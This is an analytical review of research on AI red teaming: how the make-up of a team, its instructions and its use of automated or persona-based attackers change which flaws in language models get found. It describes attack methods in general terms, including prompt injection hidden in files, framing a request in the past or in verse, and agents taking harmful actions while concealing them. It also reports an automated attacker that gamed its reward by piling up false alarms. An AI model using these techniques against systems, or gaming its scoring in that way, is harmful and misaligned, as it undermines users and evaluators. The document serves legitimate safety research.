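But testers who work separately cannot learn from one another. *Team Creativity/Innovation in Culturally Diverse Teams*, another meta-analysis, found that cultural diversity was associated with more creativity when people worked in the same place on tasks that required cooperation, but not when they worked apart or on independent tasks. If that applies to red teams, separating the testers could remove the benefit of diversity along with the conflict. However, Wallrich and colleagues found no significant effect of how much a task required people to depend on one another.

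*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compares two methods: people work alone and the group keeps the best answer, or each person improves on the previous person's answer. Its simulations and experiments suggest that the better method depends on the complexity of the problem and on an aspect of individual skill. A red team could have its members work alone first and then share their findings, so that early discussion does not send everyone after the same flaw.

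Pooling separate reports also requires someone to recognise a good one. *The more the merrier?*, a study of groups whose members worked separately, found that large groups may do worse on complex problems when it is hard to show that an answer is right. The discovery formula leaves out this step, because it counts a flaw as found as soon as one tester finds it. If a suicide-prevention counsellor reports an answer about painkillers and an engineer dismisses the report, the company doesn't benefit from the counsellor's expertise.

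### What newcomers add

Bug bounty programmes come closer to the situation in the formula, because many people search the same product separately and the company pays for each new flaw. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside hackers.

Each researcher's returns from a single programme diminished quickly. The frequency of earning a k-th reward from the same programme was proportional to k^−1.85, so a twentieth reward was about 28% as common as a tenth. Later rewards tended to be larger, but not by enough to make up for this. When rewards were counted across all programmes, the frequency fell more slowly, in proportion to k^−1.05, so researchers did better by moving between products.

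The number of valid reports rose in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers in a programme, so a programme with twice as many researchers received about 2.1 times as many valid reports. Maillart and colleagues suggest that both results arise because each person's unique combination of skills and mindset reveals some flaws and then no more. They advise companies to focus on recruiting people who have not yet examined the product, rather than on keeping those who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to choose which hackers to employ, because this treats hackers as interchangeable and may discourage those who do not expect a job.

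The advice is sensible, but the data do not fully support the explanation. According to the discovery formula, twice as many similar testers on one product should find fewer than twice as many different flaws, because they increasingly find the same ones. The figure of 2.1 comes from comparing different programmes. A large, well-known product probably has more flaws and attracts more hackers, so a company that doubled the number of people on its own programme might see a much smaller increase.

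People may also stop finding flaws because they have stopped looking. In the researchers' simplest analysis, each new programme opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. A hacker who left for a new product might have found more flaws in the old one if she had stayed. The researchers had no record of how long anyone spent searching, so they could not tell whether a hacker had lost interest or reached the limit of her skill.

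They did not record the hackers' professions or backgrounds either. A newcomer might find more because she knows something the others don't, or because she has not yet tried her usual tricks on that product. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing groups with different members on the same system. A company that wants fresh attention can rotate testers with similar training, but one that needs different knowledge has to recruit from other fields.

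## Does the make-up of an AI red team change what it finds?

Unlike the bug bounty data, some studies of AI red teams include information about the attackers, but very few have compared attackers with different backgrounds on the same system.

Suppose a pharmacist joins a team of engineers testing a chatbot. She may be better at getting it to give a dangerous answer, which would raise the attack success rate. She may ask about drug interactions the engineers would never have thought of, so the team looks for different flaws. Or she may notice that the dose in an answer an engineer has already seen could kill a child. Researchers have to measure these effects separately because they call for different decisions. If the pharmacist is only better at recognising harm, the engineers can do the attacking and send her the transcripts. If she thinks of different questions, she needs to be there when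 the team decides what to attack.

### Attackers and judges from the targeted group

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct comparison. In January 2024, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, paid people living in the United States to try to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and collected 8,360 conversations. They told each attacker which rule to break, how hard to push and what kind of user to imitate. For rules about hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, they also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. They assigned half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and half to other people.

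Two annotators then used a four-point scale to rate whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged conversations about health, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Members of the targeted group annotated 62% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, which let the researchers compare their judgements with other people's.

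| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Conversations that annotators flagged, both rules | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Conversations flagged for hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations flagged for stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

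Attackers who targeted their own group did slightly better than other attackers by one measure and slightly worse by the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. They may still have had an advantage that the study was too small to confirm, because the six-point gap in attacks that broke any rule was as large as the gap between annotators.

Annotators from the targeted group flagged significantly more conversations, though only the difference for hate speech was significant on its own. The size of the overall gap is uncertain because the paper gives three different figures for the share of conversations that other annotators flagged: 30% in the text, 39% in the main results table and 38% in an appendix. The table above uses 39%, which is closest to the separate rates for the two rules, both 41%. Even 39% looks slightly too low, because a combined rate should lie between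 the separate rates. The gap may therefore be about four points, not six, and is very unlikely to be the fifteen implied by the 30% figure.

The annotators also objected to different things. Members of the targeted group more often flagged indirect references to the group and supposedly flattering stereotypes. Other annotators more often flagged conversations in which the chatbot failed to object to a user's prejudiced remark, and were more likely to excuse an answer with a disclaimer. No independent standard showed who was right. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people should have a special say over what counts as hateful towards their own group. That is a reason to include them whether or not they are more accurate.

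The experiment also didn't test whether a team's make-up affects which prejudices its members think to look for. A woman might think of a prejudice against women that no man on the team would consider testing, but the researchers told everyone whom to target and measured how well they carried out the assignment. The attackers could choose only the topic of conversation. All the attacks were in English, and the targets differed only in race and gender.

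### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Other research confirms that people judge the same output differently. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), a demographically balanced group of raters assessed harm, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of safety policy. Weidinger and colleagues cite DICES among several studies in which race, gender or region influenced people's judgements of objectionable content.

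*DICES Dataset* warns that some of the disagreement may be noise, because raters make mistakes and researchers set confusing tasks. A company that treats every disagreement as a difference in values will take some careless answers too seriously. But always following the majority could mean ignoring the only rater who understood an insult. The paper also leaves open how many raters a conversation needs and whether a smaller panel would capture the same differences. The raters only read conversations, so their ratings cannot show whether a varied team would have produced different conversations.

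Agreement was also poor in an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had three reviewers rate how successful each of 1,000 attacks had been. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure and left out the attacker, agreement rose to 0.55.

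The problem remains when software is the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. It then applied eight automated judges from these papers to the same answers. One judge counted 1.9% of 520 answers from Meta's Llama 3 as successful attacks, and another counted 7.7%. The first rated Llama 3 as safer than the older Llama 2, and the other rated it as less safe. A human reader found little difference between the models.

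All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the two models' 1,040 answers, and that verdict was nearly always that the attack had failed. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human reader considered harmful. The choice of judge therefore mattered most for harmful answers, which are the ones a red team is looking for.

The human reader was one of the researchers, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this person's knowledge affected the labels. Someone who can program can tell whether malicious code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. If two red teams judge their own attacks, the team that knows more may report a higher success rate for the same outputs, or a lower one if, for example, a chemist on the team can see that a frightening recipe would not work.

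### What people think to look for

Personal experience appears to influence which flaws people look for. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) used think-aloud interviews, diaries and workshops to study how ordinary users uncover harmful behaviour in algorithms. Participants' encounters with prejudice strongly guided what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. Talking to other users also helped them make sense of what they found.

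This is good evidence about how people search, but the researchers did not compare different kinds of team or count the flaws each missed. Such a comparison is hard with volunteers outside a study because, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) points out, the many users who take part in an audit may have no explicit or consistent goal.

One reason to involve people without technical training, according to *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), is that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of. The researchers built IndieLabel, a tool that lets ordinary users audit Perspective API, a program that many websites use to score how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), laypeople who used the tool found the problems that technical experts had already reported and some biases that nobody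 had flagged.

That result suggests outsiders can add coverage. However, the laypeople had a new tool that the earlier experts lacked. A second group of experts with the same tool might also have found something new.

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, and employers may rank their graduates below equally capable people from Seoul. Each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

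Participants drew on incidents from their own lives. One worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he tested how the chatbot would speak about a tutor like him. An engineer abroad who didn't know this stereotype would be unlikely to think of that test. Several participants believed that outsiders would have asked shallower questions.

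The study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from the 63% whether they were right. Participants also chose which chatbot to attack, could use the researchers' sample prompts, and marked their own attempts. Those who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), perhaps because they were better attackers or because they recognised more of the answers as biased. Kim and colleagues call for a study that directly compares members of the targeted group with non-members.

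The work also raised participants' distress by about one standard deviation and lowered their opinion of their group, although their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Most still wanted more time, and many said the experience had made them more critical of AI. A company that recruits people for their experience of prejudice is asking them to provoke insults against themselves, which it does not ask of its engineers.

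### Experts, crowds and languages

Subject experts have a clear advantage in judging technical answers. Some of the 324 crowdworkers in Anthropic's exercise asked the model how to make bombs or illegal drugs. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these workers could tell if the answers would work, so they suggested bringing in specialist organisations. Weidinger and colleagues followed the same reasoning in using medical professionals and fact-checkers, but did not report how the ratings would have changed without these experts.

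Experts may also look for different flaws. Kim and colleagues report that medical professionals who joined red teams for healthcare AI identified serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks, but none on the model's ability to write computer code, although its developers had trained it partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues thought that more domain experts might have filled this gap, but so might telling the crowdworkers that such attacks were welcome.

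In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found a type of successful attack that was missing from the crowdworkers' data. The staff knew the models much better and were not paid for each set of conversations. Some crowdworkers repeated one simple request with a few words changed, which let them finish more tasks for the same effort. Comparing employees with crowdworkers therefore also means comparing two ways of paying people.

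There is even less evidence about languages. The attackers in both American studies lived in the United States, and Kim and colleagues worked entirely in Korean, so none of these studies compared teams that spoke different languages. A team needs a Korean speaker to judge a Korean answer, and she will probably know of insults that have no English equivalent, but nobody knows how many more flaws she would find than a colleague with a good translation tool. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, criticise AI benchmarks for concentrating on English and recommend involving the public and people outside machine learning in evaluation. They argue for this but do not measure what it would add.

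### A few people do most of the attacking

About 50 of the crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's exercise. This figure counts all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so it doesn't measure skill. Ganguli and colleagues estimated skill separately and found that only some workers were particularly effective.

A large team can therefore be much less varied in practice than its membership list suggests. If 50 people make most of the attacks, their backgrounds matter more than those of the other 274. The researchers had demographic information on only 115 workers. They collected it anonymously, so they could not test whether people with different backgrounds used different attacks or succeeded more often.

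Public competitions show a similar pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results of one competition. The 464 participants tried to make AI agents take harmful actions without revealing those actions in their final replies. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

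The 8,648 successful attacks exploited fewer than 8,648 different flaws. The researchers removed exact duplicates but counted two attacks separately even if they differed by only one word. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another.

An earlier, larger contest had almost 2,000 participants, who made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of them successful. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks hidden in third-party material succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly by the user. The task can therefore make a big difference to the success rate. If a company gave one team mostly third-party documents to work with and another only a chat window, it could easily mistake the resulting difference in success rates for a difference in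 talent.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that, in a conventional computer security contest, participants who said they knew a lot about both AI and security contests generally scored highest. Among those who knew AI well but had little experience of such contests, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither kind of expertise, 85% completed at most one challenge. Participants rated their own expertise and could use AI, so the result may not apply to people attacking an AI model. But it suggests that a team of newcomers to both subjects would struggle, however varied their backgrounds.

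When a few people account for most of the results, comparing one varied team with one uniform team is almost useless. The varied team may win because it happened to include an exceptional attacker. Researchers need to compare many teams of each kind or measure each person's skill beforehand.

Answering this question also requires information about the red-teamers, which studies often do not collect. In *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), seven experts spent 144 hours attacking a defence against prompt injection, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers kept the attacks but deliberately collected nothing about the experts. This protected the experts' privacy, but it also means that nobody can use the attacks to learn whether different kinds of expert found different weaknesses.

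### When only the instructions change

Red teams differ in their instructions as well as their members. Michael Feffer, who led the 2024 survey of red-teaming practice, worked with Qian and other colleagues on an experiment about instructions, reported in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found 13 ways they varied, such as the length of the instructions, whether they included examples and whether they defined harm. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named a particular risk and listed its subcategories.

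The researchers then took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers, including Anthropic's and the Korean study's. An AI model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, from a broad category to one specific harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same AI model followed each set to create 100 attacks on each of five target models, for a total of 22,500. Another model judged the 20,812 attacks that produced usable answers.

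| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad category of harm | 18.3% |
| Subcategory | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

All four features were statistically significant predictors of success, even though the attacker was the same throughout. The most effective level of detail depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, the success rate was highest, at 22.7%, when the instructions named one specific harm. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broad category to 12.5% with a specific harm. The researchers suggest that naming a severe physical harm made well-guarded models more likely to refuse.

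The researchers controlled only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the effects they appear to have may be due to another feature of those texts. Length was measured after the rewriting. The 20,812 results come from only 45 sets of instructions, and attacks based on the same set are likely to resemble one another. The statistical tests did not fully account for this, so they may make the effects look more certain than they are.

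No people took part in the experiment. A human attacker can ignore a bad example or ask the organiser what an instruction means, so people might respond less strongly than the AI attacker did. But they might respond more strongly, for instance if a long list of rules bored them. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable AI model, but that does not show how people would behave.

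Even so, the results suggest that a difference in instructions could be mistaken for a difference between teams. Suppose a company gives its engineers a page of general advice and gives a group of doctors a guide with examples of dangerous medical answers. If the doctors succeed in 22% of their attacks and the engineers in 14%, the company may conclude that medical knowledge makes better attackers. In the simulations, one AI attacker's success rate differed by almost that much depending on whether its instructions included examples.

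Detailed instructions can also hide a real difference between teams. A doctor may be the only person who would think of testing what a chatbot says about mixing two medicines, but if the organiser puts this on a list, the engineers will test it too. This may be one reason Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between attackers, since they told everyone which rule to break and which group to target.

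The flaws that red teamers look for can depend strongly on how the exercise is set up. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from their own study, Anthropic's exercise and the 2023 event at DEF CON by topic. Bias involving gender and race, particularly against women, was the main topic of 25% of the conversations in their own study, where the instructions asked for it, but of only 4% at Anthropic and 1% at DEF CON. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of the conversations at Anthropic and 1% in Weidinger and colleagues' study. The three exercises had different participants, instructions and target models, so these figures cannot show how much the make-up of the team mattered.

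All three groups also neglected much of what bothers ordinary users. The researchers compared their conversations with 3,165 that real users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behavior. About 30% of the flagged conversations were about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of those from the three exercises. Another 13% were about software or image analysis, which came up in only 12 of the red teams' 11,626 conversations. The gap exists partly because attackers in the researchers' own study could not upload files. But many flaws turn up in everyday use, and people whose job is to provoke a chatbot may never ask it for ordinary advice.

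### An experiment that would isolate composition

Although researchers cannot randomly assign people's professions, they can test the effect of professional diversity by randomly assigning people to teams. They could recruit security testers and health professionals and have each person attack a practice chatbot for two hours. They would then form four-person teams of only security testers, only health professionals, or two of each. Within each profession, they would group people with similar practice scores and randomly assign people from each group to teams, so that the teams had roughly equal skill.

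Mixed teams need to be compared with both kinds of uniform team, all security testers and all health professionals. If a mixed team beats four security testers, that may be because health professionals are better at attacking this chatbot, in which case four of them would do better still. Variety itself helps only if the mixed teams find more than either kind of uniform team.

Every team would attack the same model version for the same number of hours, with the same pay and software, including any AI assistants. Members would first work alone, as in the discovery model, and then share their findings and continue together. Researchers could then see whether a team gains from discussion as well as from having different members.

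Half of the teams of each kind would receive open instructions to find anything harmful, and the other half would receive a detailed list of harms. The wording would be the same for every team within each half. If mixed teams did better only under the open instructions, their value would lie in thinking of what to test, and a company might get much of the benefit by asking a few experts to write the list.

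A separate panel of security specialists, health professionals and members of affected groups should decide which attacks count, so that the teams do not judge their own. The panel would judge all the outputs without knowing who had produced them, and would group reports that described the same flaw. Its members should record their individual ratings before discussing them, because a majority vote could override the only person who understood an answer.

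The researchers would report the effects of composition separately:

- For attack success, they would count how many attempts produced an output that the panel considered harmful, and compare attempts at the same kind of harm.
- For the flaws sought, they would record the topics each team tested and the number of different flaws it found, including flaws that no other kind of team found.
- For recognition, they would have every participant rate the same set of outputs from other people's attacks. They would count false alarms as well as missed harms, since someone who flags everything will never miss anything.

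The researchers could also train several flaws into the model beforehand, as Anthropic did when it asked four teams to find a hidden objective. They would then know some of what each team had missed. But they would have to choose the flaws carefully, because a set of mainly medical errors would favor the health professionals.

The number of teams matters more than the number of attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two kinds of team, researchers need about 17 teams of each kind, or 204 people for all three kinds. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 64 teams of each kind, or 768 people. Testing whether the effect of composition depends on the instructions would take even more people. These are large numbers for a laboratory study, but two public competitions have attracted 464 and almost 2,000 participants.

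In a cheaper version, everyone would work alone and a computer would combine their reports. With 20 security testers and 20 health professionals, researchers could form 36,100 mixed teams of four and 4,845 uniform teams from each profession. These teams would share members, so the result would still depend on 40 people, and a single brilliant attacker would appear in thousands of teams. This version also could not measure what people gain from working together.

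NIST recommends both demographic and professional diversity, and the effect of demographic diversity needs a separate experiment. For example, the researchers could recruit only nurses with similar practice scores and vary the mix of nationalities on each team. Participants would have to let the researchers link their backgrounds to their attacks, which could be done with random codes instead of names. They should be free to stop at any time without losing pay, as participants in the Korean study were.

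## Can AI attackers supply variety that human teams lack?

A company can run 200 attacking programs overnight, even if it can't find 200 volunteers for a red-teaming experiment. Each program can try thousands of prompts, and its operator can tell it to write like a fraudster, a nurse or a teenager. But more prompts do not necessarily expose more flaws. If a chatbot reveals a customer's address when someone asks in verse, a program may submit the request as a limerick, a sonnet and a haiku and record three successes, even though the developer has only one flaw to fix.

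### Searching for new kinds of failure

A program that earns points only for successful attacks will tend to repeat the first trick that works. Its designers can also reward novelty, for example by scoring each attack as

score = harm + b × distance from earlier attacks,

where harm is a judge model's rating of the target's answer and b sets how much novelty counts. The hard part is defining distance. Software can easily count the words that two prompts share, but it has trouble telling whether two failures have the same cause. If the program earns points for unusual wording, it may find little else.

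Another method is to keep the best example of each kind of attack. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, fills in a grid whose rows might be types of harm, such as encouraging discrimination, and whose columns might be styles of attack, such as misspelling words. A language model rewrites an existing attack to fit one square, and a judge model compares the result with the attack already there and keeps the more effective one. This prevents the program from filling the grid with one successful trick.

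A full grid shows that attacks succeeded in many categories, but the same flaw may explain several of them. A model that will answer almost any question if it is set in the 1920s could fail in every row for that reason. People also choose the rows and columns beforehand, so the program doesn't search for harms they left out. The wording of their instructions also affects the results, as Feffer and colleagues' simulations showed.

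### The Go-Explore experiments

Researchers first used the Go-Explore algorithm on games. It saves each new situation it reaches, then returns to one it has rarely visited and tries something different from there. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) used it to attack an AI agent that could read files, send email and run commands. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers hid malicious instructions in files that the agent might read.

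An alarm went off whenever the agent did something suspicious, but 70–90% of the alarms were false. The researchers counted an attack as verified only if hidden instructions led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. They then compared four ways of using 180 seconds of search time.

| Attacker | Alarms | Verified attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
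| Three simple agents with the same strategy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Three agents with different strategies | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| One enhanced agent | 26 | 5 | 1 |

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that a single enhanced agent finds more attacks, while a group finds more types of attack. They classify attacks by what the attack made the target do, such as write a file or read a secret, so counting types comes closer to counting separate flaws than counting different words would. But the comparison rests on only ten verified attacks. In each group, one agent found all the attacks and the other two found none, so the different strategies added nothing.

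Chance could easily have produced these results. The researchers ran each comparison with a single random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Elsewhere in the study, they ran the same settings with five seeds and got anywhere from 0 to 16 alarms. In one run, a simple agent facing a target with a safety filter found six verified attacks of three types, more attacks and more types than any attacker in the table.

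The researchers also tested larger groups, giving each agent its own 60 seconds and a different seed. Twenty agents found four types of attack. A hundred agents found 54 attacks but no new types, so repeating the same method eventually stopped adding variety. With the filter on, groups of every size found one type, although the single agent had earlier found three. These inconsistent results make it hard to say how many agents a company would need.

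One experiment illustrates the danger of rewarding the wrong thing. The program earned 10 points for reaching a new situation, 5 for each alarm and 100 for each verified attack, with extra points for serious attacks. In a run with this scoring as the only enhancement, it set off 18 alarms but produced no verified attacks. It could collect points from false alarms, much as a human tester might if a company paid for every report without checking it.

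### Simulated people and real ones

Giving an AI attacker a character to play seems a more direct way to imitate a varied team. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming. A language model rewrote each attack as a particular person might have phrased it. Two personas were experts in manipulation and two were ordinary users. In other versions, the model invented a new persona to suit each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged whether they succeeded.

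In an extension with the same short title, *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six target models from three companies. The table gives attack success rates and a score for variety of wording, which is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Persona | Success, 2025 | Variety, 2025 | Success, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
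| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

The expert personas succeeded more often in both studies. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly better than no persona in 2025 but slightly worse in 2026, when the targets included more models. Inventing a new persona for each prompt improved wording most consistently, which is unsurprising because the character kept changing.

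These two studies measured successes and differences in wording, but neither counted separate flaws. The historical revisionist often succeeded by moving a request into the past. Hundreds of its successes could come from one flaw, and fixing it might stop them all. The studies' other measures of variety compared the meaning of prompts, which doesn't show whether the prompts exposed different flaws.

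Neither study compared the personas with real people of the kinds they imitated. Deng and colleagues stated in 2025 that their method was not designed to reproduce what such people would do, and that the personas could be stereotypical. In the 2026 study, 11 practitioners who test AI systems for a living wrote their own personas and tried the resulting attacks. One thought most of the prompts sounded like "outgroup" members describing a group rather than people who belonged to it.

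A persona may leave out what the private tutor in the Korean study knew from his own work. A language model can play a Korean tutor, but it will produce his test only if something in its training or instructions suggests it. The model that generates the persona may also lack the knowledge the company hoped to gain from the tutor.

Personas also leave the judging unchanged, where Weidinger and colleagues found the clearest difference between members of the targeted group and other people. PersonaTeaming gave the attacker a new persona but kept the same GPT-4o judge. If that judge failed to recognise an insult, a more realistic persona would not have helped.

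The practitioners still found the personas a useful source of ideas. All of them said their personas had led to attacks they would not have thought of, even though they had written the personas themselves. One described themselves as a product designer, and the program produced a request for a speech against spending time on accessibility for disabled people, which the target model fulfilled.

Participants who spent more effort editing the program's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). But there were only 11 participants, and writing more personas left less time for editing. Everyone used the persona tool last, after practising with two other methods. The result is a reason to treat a persona's first attempt as a draft, though a larger study might not confirm it.

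Personas may also spare people some distress. Practitioners were more willing to push towards harmful content when they wrote about a fictional character than about themselves. This could help people who would otherwise have to provoke insults against their own group, as the Korean participants did. However, a more fictional character may be less like the people who use the product.

### Several models, several viewpoints?

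A company could use attackers built on models from different developers instead of having one model play different characters. This will help less if the models share blind spots, as human testers can.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a public ranking with answers from 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a ranking of 349 models by the company Hugging Face, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

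Models from the same company agreed with each other more than models from different companies did. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. A red team that picks the best model from each of three developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, people will choose it too, and the study did not compare models with people. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, using creative tasks. It found that answers from different language models resembled one another much more than answers from different people did. Creative tasks are closer to inventing attacks than a multiple-choice test is, though neither study involved red teaming.

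Correlated errors cause particular trouble when one model judges another. The same research found that judge models overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes. In an automated red team, an attacker might provoke dangerous medical advice, only for the judge to accept it because the judge makes the same error as the target.

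Models that often make the same mistakes can still find different flaws. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A red team can investigate a flaw that only one model reports, where a majority vote would discard it, but the team then needs a way to tell whether that model is right.

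Direct tests on software give a more hopeful picture. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had 24 combinations of models and supporting software each scan the same program twice. The program passes requests between applications and language models, and its vulnerabilities were not public at the time. The scans found 265 vulnerabilities that the researchers confirmed. The best model found 160 of them (60%), while 38 of the 265 (14%) were found by only one model.

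The models found different vulnerabilities, but part of the difference was luck. A typical scan found only 68–91% of what the same model found over two scans. The experiment also compares two scans by the best model with 48 scans by all the models. If the best model had run 48 times, it would probably have found more than 160 vulnerabilities. The experiment therefore can't show how much a company gains from using different models rather than running one of them again.

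Repeated AI scans can differ a great deal. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran models five times on the same JavaScript code with the same instructions. Of the 161 reports that did not match a conventional scanner's findings, 80 appeared in only one run. The 158 reports that did match were much more stable, with 134 appearing in every run. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner, and the unmatched reports could be false alarms as well as real discoveries.

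Older models seem to have been more alike. *QuiLL* (2025) tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 on publicly known vulnerabilities. The models largely recognised the same ones, and none could explain certain others. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested newer models and let them report whatever they found, which leaves more room for differences. Neither study had human experts search the same code, so neither shows whether the models found anything a human team would have missed.

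### The PHP vulnerabilities

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers fixed two critical vulnerabilities that researchers had found with the help of AI. The vulnerabilities could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reported that affected versions went back more than ten years.

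People had already searched the code for flaws. The security company Quarkslab audited it in 2024 (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025, *PHP-SRC audit*). The auditors reported 17 security issues, two of them high-severity (Solar Designer, 2025, *Security audit of PHP*).

The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known since 2024 about the flaw underlying the problem fixed in October, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). It had not worked out how anyone could exploit the flaw or how to repair it. People had missed the danger. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at the Google-owned security company Wiz, said that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

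At the foundation's request, the security company Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July. On 11 August, its researcher Ryan Austin found an exploitable vulnerability. Wiz came across the problem separately. Tzadik had asked an AI agent whether a weakness in WordPress, a program for running websites, would also work against a similar program called Drupal. Eight hours later, as UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early* recounts, the agent reported that the weakness would not work against Drupal, but that it had found a problem in PHP along the way.

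Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Hardware credits Wiz with an additional vulnerability, while MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that Wiz independently discovered both. Either way, two teams with overlapping tools found related flaws within weeks of each other. Attackers with similar models might have found them soon afterwards, so a company has good reason to fix the flaws that AI finds easily.

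The agents contributed persistence as much as a new point of view. Tzadik said the agents could test many ideas at once and do months of research in hours or days. A human expert who suspects a weakness may give up on it because proving it dangerous would take too long. An agent can keep trying, which matters most when someone has already seen a flaw and dismissed it.

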